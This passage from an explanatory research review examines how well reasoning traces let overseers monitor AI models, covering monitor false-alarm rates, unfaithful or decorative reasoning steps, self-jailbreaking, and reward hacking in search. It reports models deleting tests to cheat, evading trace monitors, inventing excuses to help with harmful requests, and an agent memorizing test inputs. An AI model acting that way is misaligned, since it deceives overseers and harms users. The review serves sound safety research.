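The setup may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, and the traces with and without clues came from different kinds of prompt. The experiment also didn't test whether o3 could recognize when a model had noticed a clue and decided not to use it, which is the case that matters most for dropped branches. Each model either used a clue or never received one.

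### A rejected plan is not misbehavior

Suppose a coding model carries out 10,000 tasks and cheats on 1% of them. It mentions the plan to cheat in 80% of the runs where it cheats, and in 5% of the others, where it considers cheating and decides against it. A monitor that raises an alarm at every mention produces:

- 100 × 0.80 = 80 true alarms
- 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false alarms

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are right. This monitor has a g-mean² of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. It would have the same score if the model cheated on half of the tasks, but then 94% of the monitor's alarms would be right. Because the score doesn't depend on how common misbehavior is, it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many alarms a reviewer will have to dismiss. Even with the error rates of METR's detector, only 21% of alarms would be right if 1% of runs were bad.

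Serious misbehavior may be much rarer than 1%. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no conversation outside the tests reached the highest severity level. If models mentioned a rejected plan in 5% of 20 million runs, a monitor that flagged every such run would raise a million alerts.

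In the example, the monitor reads all 495 harmless traces correctly but mistakenly treats a plan as evidence that the model carried it out. The obvious remedy is to compare the trace with the model's actions. If the model wrote about deleting a test and the test is still there, overseers can probably dismiss the alarm. Suppose this check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 76 true and 50 false alarms would remain, so roughly 60% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The check works less well when the harm is hard to see in the actions, which is also when a trace is most valuable.

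*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages of review OpenAI uses for its own agents: probes that read the model's activations, a model that reviews the run, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. In a system like this, a mention of a bad plan can start an inquiry without stopping the run.

Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when the model can easily repeat a step. In the example, the system could also discard every flagged run and repeat the task until a run raised no alarm. If the attempts are independent, this takes about 6% more runs and reduces cheating from 1% to 0.2%. In the remaining cases, the model did not write about cheating in its trace, so a developer who then trained on the surviving runs might teach it to keep its plans out of the trace.

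Discarding the flagged runs also loses information. A model may decide not to delete a test because deleting it would leave the bug in place, or because a reviewer would notice. The second reason suggests that the model might delete the test if nobody were checking, so an overseer should investigate even though the run did no harm. If a model considers and rejects deleting tests far more often on one set of tasks than on others, those tasks may be impossible to pass honestly, and a developer can fix them before a model starts cheating.

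### Text for the task, but not for the bad idea

All this assumes that the model writes the bad plan down. The main criticism of the necessity argument is that a model may need to write to do its task without needing to write about what an overseer cares about. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of necessity, using the example of a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to detect whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

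| Level | What the model needs the trace for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could make the diagnosis without writing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It writes to convert laboratory values, then takes age into account silently |
| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor is looking for | Age subtly biases the written reasoning, and the model can't apply its influence separately |
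| 3.m | At least m passes in a row devoted mainly to that factor | The model reasons about age at length |

To test the lower levels, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records with up to 22 details and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one detail at a time and measured how much less often the model reached the right diagnosis. To make sure the trace was necessary, they looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of being right without one.

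In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either detail as a reason.

The model might have used these details silently at the end, which would be level 1. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces the model had written without the detail and found the point where it settled on an answer. They then added the detail to the record, kept the model's internal state for the trace fixed, and had the model answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of that of the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore come through the written reasoning, even though the model hadn't stated it there.

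The best reply comes from the same researchers, who expect traces to become monitorable at level 3.m if m is large enough. A model can spread a slight bias toward one diagnosis over many steps that are mainly about something else, but a plan to disable a safeguard and avoid detection probably needs many steps of its own. This fits the other results fairly well. Models needed dedicated reasoning to decode METR's hard clues, and that reasoning appeared in the traces. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed sycophancy, which needs no such reasoning.

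The reply is still a hypothesis, since the new experiments didn't reach level 3.m and used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. It also applies more strongly to some rejected plans than to others. A model that works out in detail how to deceive a reviewer and then drops the idea would probably leave a written record. But deleting a failing test is so simple that a model could consider and reject it without writing anything.

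More ideas may become simple in this sense as models improve. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text, and they expect traces to become harder to monitor. OpenAI also says Astra could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to try.

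### Can weaker readers follow the backtracking?

Even when the search is in the text, the monitor may be a smaller and cheaper model than the one it oversees, and many abandoned attempts might make the text harder for it to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied this with 84,396 traces from 12 open models. They gave a weak model longer and longer opening parts of a correct trace and had it finish the problem each time. They counted the trace as useful to the weak model if that model did well across the whole range of lengths. A separate language model counted the backtracking steps.

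Across all 12 models, those that backtracked more tended to write traces that were slightly more useful to weak readers, but the relationship is weak. QwQ-32B backtracked the most, and its traces ranked fourth for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and DeepSeek-R1 third, and both wrote long, repetitive traces with many reversals. Magistral-Small wrote short traces with little backtracking and ranked last.

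The researchers also had weak models judge whether mathematics traces were correct. They scored the judgments with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged errors that were real. When the reasoning models had made the errors themselves, the weak models averaged 0.80 on Kimi-K2's traces, 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's, and 0.47 on those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which solved more problems and backtracked less. A strong model can skip steps that a weaker one needs to follow the reasoning.

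These are correlations between models that differ in many ways, so they don't show that adding backtracking would make a trace easier to check. Also, the monitors were checking for mathematical errors rather than bad intentions. On graduate-level science questions, the link between useful traces and better monitoring disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. A weak model can check arithmetic line by line, but if it lacks the relevant chemistry knowledge, it can't assess whether the stronger model was right to abandon an approach.

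## The view that most written reversals change nothing

Skeptics argue that most written reversals don't change what a model does. In their view, training gives models a habit of writing phrases like "Wait" because such phrases are common in successful attempts. Suppose a coding model writes that it could delete a failing test, adds "Wait, that would only hide the bug", and then repairs the program. A monitor would naturally conclude that the second thought prevented the cheating, but skeptics think the model would usually have made the same repair without writing it.

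If most written reversals change nothing, both views above lose much of their support. A reversal with no effect can't undo a mistake, and an overseer learns more from it about how the model writes than about how it decides.

Barez, Wu and colleagues make a general version of this argument in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call traces "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability" and set three conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must include all the important causes of the answer. This is stricter than the definition of faithfulness given earlier, because a trace that accurately reported bad reasoning would fail the first condition. To test the second condition, they suggest replacing a statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant.

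In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the right length is 13, and then uses 13 in a later step without comment. A person who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have found the right length without writing down how. If a model can correct an error without writing the correction, some of the corrections it does write may be unnecessary.

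Barez and colleagues worry about how people use traces. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret models, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems. They support continuing to use traces to communicate with people, but want causal tests before anyone relies on a trace as an explanation. They review many kinds of unfaithful trace but don't measure how often written reversals matter.

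### Most second looks confirm the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured whether one kind of reversal changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model marked each line where a trace reached a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94% of them. The researchers called the text between one answer and the next a reflection, and compared the answers before and after it.

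More than 90% of the reflections ended with the answer the model already had. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, though we would expect the opposite if doubt prompted reflection.

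Skeptics still have to explain why models that reflect more tend to do better. To find out, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth answer, using the same total amount of text each time. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and later reflection contributed 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that traces with many reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

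They also tried to teach correction directly. They trained some models on traces that all included a wrong answer and its later correction, and others on traces that never did. The first group was no better at correcting its own wrong answers. Reinforcement learning also did little to improve correction in two open models that the researchers examined before and after training. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

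These results are good evidence that models rarely change a finished answer. But the small percentages understate how useful reflection is, because a model that is usually right at first has few errors to correct. Qwen3-8B averaged 80.9% accuracy when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer and 84.7% when it ran to the end. Continuing thus cut its error rate by about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%. On AIME 2025, a hard math competition, stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Some of that loss may come from the small model used to detect the first answer, which could misclassify an intermediate result as an answer.

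Counting reflections also gives a lot of weight to repetition. If a model corrects its answer once and then confirms the new answer nine times, only a tenth of its reflections are corrective, even though that one correction determined the final answer.

More importantly, the "first try" includes everything a model writes before its first complete answer. In the 24 puzzle, the model gives up on 8 × 3 before it has an answer, so Kang and colleagues would count that backtrack as part of the first try. In the traces that Lee and colleagues labeled, about three-quarters of the checks were on intermediate steps rather than finished answers. On harder problems, the first answer comes later in the trace, which leaves more room for abandoned approaches that this method doesn't examine.

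### Changes of approach often go with wrong answers

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in a trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning, saved copies along the way, and sampled eight responses per problem from each copy at several levels of randomness. This produced more than a million traces. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out.

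A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included a phrase from a long list, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and GPT-4o judged that the model had really revised its plan. Unclear cases counted as no shift. Of all traces, 6.31% contained a shift.

Traces with a shift were much less accurate. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which did all three tasks:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
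|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| All tasks | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

The bottom row is misleading because about 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved. The overall gap would be large even if shifts had no effect on any task. On crosswords, traces with a shift did better, but the advantage lost statistical significance after adjustment for differences between clues.

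Mathematics is the better test, and the gap there was 18 points. Part of the gap arises because harder problems lead to both more shifts and more wrong answers. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points.

Even that comparison can make a useful habit look harmful, because there is more reason to change course when an attempt is going badly. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 60 attempts it meets no difficulty and keeps its approach, and 54 of those succeed. In the other 40 it runs into a contradiction. It changes approach in 20 of these, and 6 succeed. It keeps its approach in the other 20, and 2 succeed. Changing approach has tripled the chance of success after a contradiction. But over all 100 attempts, those with a change succeed 30% of the time, while those without one succeed 70% of the time (56 of 80).

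To measure the effect of reconsidering, researchers need to control when it happens. In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this by running the model again after it had answered, with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The small Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on the 20% of responses where the model's word choices had been least certain, and by about 6 points on the rest.

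This result challenges the skeptics' view because it suggests that reconsidering can change answers, usually for the better. However, the researchers don't report a second attempt without the added instruction, so some of the gain may come from trying again. Reconsidering also didn't help every model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points in mathematics, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.19.

These findings are hard to apply to leading reasoning models. The models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and the instructions for mathematics limited responses to 750 tokens, which leaves little room to fail and start again. When Kang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same 500 mathematics problems, it used an average of 5,755 tokens per problem and solved 97.4% of them.

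The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, but their paper gives conflicting figures for it. Its rate of shifts in mathematics is at most 0.25% in the main text but around 5% in the appendix. R1 also solved only about half of the problems, so it was probably not working normally. Both shift rates are far below what the regular reconsideration that Marjanović and colleagues found in R1's traces would suggest, partly because the definition of a shift leaves out checks and small repairs. People also found the definition hard to apply. When volunteers labeled 20 traces, pairs of them agreed about 70% of the time on average.

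### Measuring the effect of a single step

A more direct approach is to change one step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, treat each sentence of a trace as a step and give it a True-Thinking Score. They change the numbers in a step by up to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers. Then they cut the trace off after that step, add the words "The final result is", and measure how likely the model is to give y, the answer it gave after the full trace.

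They do this twice for each step. The first time, the earlier text is intact, so the comparison shows whether the model needs the step:

N = P(y, with the original step) − P(y, with the altered step)

The second time, they have also altered the numbers in all the earlier steps. The same subtraction now gives S, which shows whether the step can lead the model to y when the work before it is wrong. The score is the average size of the two effects:

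True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

Suppose the step is a check on earlier arithmetic. With the earlier text intact, the model gives y with probability 0.98 after the original check and 0.96 after an altered one, so N is 0.02. With the earlier numbers altered, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.05, so S is 0.30. The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. Zhao and colleagues count good and bad effects alike, because they want to know only whether the model uses the step.

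A step is called decorative here if it has almost no causal effect on the answer, meaning a score of 0.005 or less. At that cutoff, the two effects add up to at most one percentage point. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

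Decorative and influential steps were mixed in the same traces, so a reader can't skip to the influential ones. Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one trace, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression and then checked the result using another method. Altering the check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

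However, most of the decorative steps were ordinary calculations, not checks or alternative approaches. The scores are evidence that models write many unnecessary sentences, but not that reversals are especially likely to change nothing.

### A check that passes should change nothing

An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has still made a real check, because a different total would have led to a correction. A model's check should likewise leave a correct answer unchanged. If first answers are usually right, real checks will usually confirm them, which weakens the inference from the results of Kang and colleagues.

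The second half of the True-Thinking Score partly answers this objection, because it tests the check when the earlier work is wrong. If the model is using the check, its answer should then move back toward y, but often it did not. Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where altered earlier steps led the model to a wrong answer even though a later check in the text was correct. When they adjusted the model's activations so that it made more use of the check, it gave the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. In those cases at least, the model had not used a written check that could have corrected its answer.

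But the test also puts checks at a disadvantage because the model has to answer immediately. Normally, a model that finds a discrepancy goes on to work out which result is wrong. Here, it has one correct step and a whole trace of altered numbers, so trusting the majority of the text may be a reasonable guess.

Demanding an immediate answer also hides how backtracking affects what the model writes next. Suppose a model writes, "Wait, this start doesn't work. I'll go back to the four numbers." If it had to answer immediately, its chance of being correct might be 2% with or without those words, so they would score close to zero. Yet without them, the model might have spent another page on 8 × 3. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher, as one would expect if early steps mainly guide the search. They acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step affects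 the answer.

They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps together and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Models can also learn from traces shortened this way. These results make it less likely that many low-scoring steps matter in combination. But a finished trace already contains the successful branch. The solution in the puzzle trace would still follow without the 8 × 3 attempt, but the model might not have found the fraction without first ruling out 8 × 3.

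A low score therefore means a step had little effect on an immediate answer. Researchers have to let the model keep writing, or use probes to look for a change inside it, to learn whether a reversal changes the rest of the reasoning.

### Steps matter more when the task is hard

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (September 2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its working, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue writing from there. The model might recover without comment, point out the error and recover, or follow the error to a wrong answer. The more often it follows the error, the more the written steps constrain what comes next.

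They used grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows how often each model followed the planted error:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

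For Gemma and Llama, the working mattered more on tasks where the model was less accurate. Different kinds of error don't explain this pattern, because when Jia and Mu changed only numbers, Gemma still followed the error 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics and 64.5% of the time on the hard arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. The automatic labels probably overstate the overall rate for the hard tasks, since human readers found a rate of 24% in a random sample where the labels gave 44%. The human readers' rate was still higher for the hard tasks than for exam questions (15%) and grade-school mathematics (0%).

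On easy problems, the skeptics seem to be largely right. Gemma nearly always reached the correct answer despite the bad step, and it explicitly corrected the error in only 1.6% of cases. Across all the tasks, the share of recoveries that involved a written correction is less certain. The language model that sorted the results labeled between 4.0% and 89.2% of recoveries as silent, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave it. The labels that produced the highest figure were closest to those of human readers, so most recoveries probably involved no written correction.

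The DeepSeek model, which learned from R1's traces, followed errors less often than the others on most tasks. This might mean that training on long reasoning teaches a model to recover from mistakes. But Jia and Mu altered the steps the model wrote after its reasoning trace had ended, so they didn't directly test the trace. All three models are also small, and the researchers planted the errors, which a model may treat differently from its own.

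Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring because on easy tasks the trace has little influence on the answer, and on hard tasks the model may follow a bad step before a monitor can intervene. The second problem seems more manageable if an agent has to wait for a monitor to read its trace before acting, since a bad step that shapes the answer is what the monitor should be looking for. The first is the larger difficulty because tasks become easier as models improve, so written reasoning that a model depends on today may later have little influence on its answers.

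The evidence on that point is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps on MATH, although those problems should be easier for them. The two methods measure different things, since one lets the model continue and the other makes it answer immediately. Neither study followed a series of improving models on the same tasks.

### Correct answers can follow invalid working

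Even when a model depends on its trace, the trace may not be a sound argument for the answer. Also in September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, among other quantities, and asks for the total number of those organs in the marsh. A program checks whether each line of the trace uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right.

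The researchers trained very small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. On problems of that length, the models' answers and traces were nearly always correct. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace.

More than half of these invalid traces had no formatting or arithmetic errors. Instead, the model used the wrong quantities. For instance, it might add the number of manatees where it should add the number of salivary glands. If both numbers happen to be 21, the sum is still correct, so a monitor that checked only the arithmetic would miss the faulty reasoning.

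The researchers then trained other models on deliberately damaged traces. One model, trained on problems paired with traces for different problems, still solved 82% of problems of familiar lengths without ever producing a valid trace. Most of those it solved were short. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with 15, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on valid traces. On longer problems it did little better than a program that always answers zero. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that the content of the working matters more on harder tasks.

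A model trained on lightly shuffled traces solved 60.1% of the 23-operation problems, slightly more than the model trained on valid traces, although none of its own traces passed the program's checks. With heavier shuffling, accuracy on the long problems fell sharply. A trace can evidently help a model reach the answer without being a valid derivation that a person could follow.

Puduppully and colleagues do not claim that traces are useless or that invalid ones are unfaithful. A model might reason well internally but write its reasoning down badly, or it might faithfully record a mistake that happened to cancel out. The 31.6% figure comes from a model trained only on traces without unnecessary steps, so it provides little evidence about reversals. It shows that a trace can become less reliable on unfamiliar problems even without pressure on the model to hide its reasoning.

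## The view that revision and search can make failures worse

Skeptics doubt that most written reversals have any effect. Other researchers worry that when a reversal does have an effect, it can replace a sound judgment with a bad one. Search raises a related worry, because a program that tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will sometimes keep a bad one that was scored too high, and the risk grows with the number of candidates.

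### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes invent such a pretext themselves. They define self-jailbreaking as a model reasoning its way past a safety guardrail to help with a malicious request when the user has not tried to deceive it.

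The tested reasoning models came from several families and had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made them by further training safety-trained models on subjects such as mathematics and code. On 313 plainly harmful requests, the original models gave harmful help less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. Self-jailbreaking appeared in the reasoning traces for 20% to 60% of those harmful responses, depending on the model.

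In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace, then gave an excuse: the user might be a researcher or a novelist, the question might be hypothetical, or the law might allow an exception. One model family, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, none of which contained its usual excuses.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated failures to recognize harm from cases where a model recognized the harm but then overrode that judgment. The second kind accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analyzed, and for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. In 57% to 59% of these cases, depending on the model, the model reasoned that adding a warning made a harmful answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent. The prompts came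 from a dataset for testing resistance to jailbreaks, so deceptive prompts probably contributed to some of the failures.

Models seem to revise away from sound judgments less often outside safety. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words. Depending on the model, revision spoiled 0% to 11% of initially correct answers and corrected 3% to 23% of wrong ones, and every model was more accurate overall after revising. Safety may differ because mathematics and coding examples always end in an answer rather than a refusal, so training on them may teach a model to look for a way to answer.

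### Does the written excuse cause the harm?

Yong and Bach identified two activation patterns in s1.1-7B, one that tracks the model's readiness to comply and one that tracks how harmful it perceives a request to be. In 102 cases of self-jailbreaking, they had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm measure by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed neither by more than 0.2. When the researchers strengthened the perceived-harm pattern just after an excuse, the model refused more often.

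The excuses evidently affect the model, but they may not determine whether it complies. The rewriting experiment measured activations rather than final responses, and the compliance measure was already high at the end of the user's request, before s1.1-7B had written anything.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that they do. The researchers trained a probe on each model's activations to predict, from the first token of a trace, whether the model would refuse. Its accuracy on four open models was 76% to 88%, with refusals and compliance weighted equally. Some traces swung between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the response.

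They also compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Most requests had the same outcome either way. When the outcome differed, reasoning made three of the models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth more likely to refuse. So reasoning can make a model less safe, but much of the rise that Yong and Bach measured may come from a general readiness to comply that the model learned in training.

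### Catching and correcting self-jailbreaking

Defenders of reasoning models reply that this failure is at least visible and that developers can train against it. The first claim has good support. When Yong and Bach compared GPT-5's labels with their own for 250 traces, GPT-5 found 93% of the traces that contained self-jailbreaking, and 94% of those it flagged were real cases. But self-jailbreaking explains only some of the harmful responses, so a monitor that looked only for self-jailbreaking would miss the others.

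Training helped too. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 examples plus 50 examples of careful safety reasoning. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. But about 37% of its safe responses followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking, so a monitor that flagged every such trace would raise many false alarms, as with the rejected plans discussed earlier.

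Mao and colleagues corrected the reasoning traces in two ways. In one version, they rewrote the part that justified helping. In the other, they left the bad reasoning in place, added a self-check that reversed it, and trained the model only on the self-check and the response. With Qwen3-32B, rewriting cut the rate of harmful responses on one set of jailbreak prompts from 35.2% to 3.2%, and the self-check cut it to 8.8%. Scores on a hard mathematics competition rose from 81.7% to 82.1% with rewriting but fell to 77.1% with the self-check. A stronger attack still succeeded 17% to 23% of the time, down from 80%.

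A model can also score well on such tests by refusing too much. Yong and Bach took their 50 examples from a dataset called STAR-1. Ri and colleagues tested models trained on STAR-1 on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The training reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same training raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%. RECAP, the recovery training described earlier, avoided extra refusals by including harmless requests, so the trade-off may not be inevitable.

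Another remedy is to have the model judge whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to do this and reports far fewer successful attacks with no loss of reasoning ability. This gives up some of what supporters of backtracking value, since a model that decides early benefits less from reconsidering later.

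### Search selects whatever the scorer ranks highest

Search can make failures more common even if the model never changes its mind. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of search, a model writes n separate candidates and a program submits the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 candidate in 200 exploits a flaw in the scorer, and the scorer always ranks that exploit first. The program then submits an exploit unless all n candidates are free of it:

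P(exploit) = 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

A single sample is bad 0.5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100 is bad about 39% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 more than 99% of the time. The model's chance of cheating on each sample is no higher at n = 1,000 than at n = 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise treats the behavior a method can reach and its budget as separate influences on how far it exploits a scorer's errors.

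The result depends heavily on the exploit scoring higher than honest work. Many scorers only pass or fail a candidate, and the program then picks at random among those that pass. For this case, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of submitting a correct candidate:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here a is the chance that a single candidate is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct and pass, the same 0.5% are exploits that pass, and everything else fails. The same reasoning gives the chance of submitting an exploit:

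| Candidates | Exploit always scores highest | Exploit merely passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.6% |

In the right-hand column, honest solutions outnumber the exploits, but on a very hard task they are too rare to do so. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 is correct, exploits make up five-sixths of the candidates that pass, and a long search will probably submit an exploit.

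Scorers that give graded marks lie between these cases. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality, and used the small models to choose among up to 12,600 responses per prompt. In some runs, as the number of responses grew, the true quality of the chosen response rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

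Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, a small search helps and a large one hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

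n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

A scorer might give correct answers one point more than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, adding more candidates starts to make the top-scoring answer less likely to be correct at about 260 candidates. If it is 1.5, this happens at about 7.

### Exploits in working search systems

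Evolutionary search keeps the best programs it has found and asks a model to edit them, so an exploit can spread from one program to the next. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) audited 600 logged searches. In a task to schedule 300 transactions efficiently, the winning program scheduled only three, yet it scored about five times as high as the best program from independent sampling. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

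When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage over independent sampling fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. One of the three search methods never selected the exploit, and all 40 of its winning programs did the full task. So a search won't necessarily exploit a flaw in its scorer.

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, have run into the same problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), exploits remained common even though a second AI agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before the search began. In one case, the system created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

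Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem in coding agents. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks with one visible set of tests and a hidden set that combined the same features. Nearly all agents passed almost all of the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three search strategies. Tree search gave OpenAI's Codex its best hidden-test results but gave another agent, OpenCode, its largest gap between visible and hidden results.

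Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse. Stronger models had smaller gaps. The researchers call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary unfinished work, such as features that work separately but fail when combined. At the other extreme, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs.

### Good branches that scorers discard

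A scorer can also do harm by rejecting good branches. If it discards a slow but legitimate fix early, the highest-scoring branch left may be a shortcut that deletes the test. Experiments on mistaken pruning have mostly measured how often it loses solutions, not how often it loses safe behavior, but the mechanism is the same.

*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the 24 puzzle, this time starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Suppose a scorer gives 82 points to the state 7, 8, 12, 80 to 7, 8, 2, and 76 to 4, 7, 1. A program that keeps only the top two states can't solve the puzzle, because only the third leads to 24, through 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

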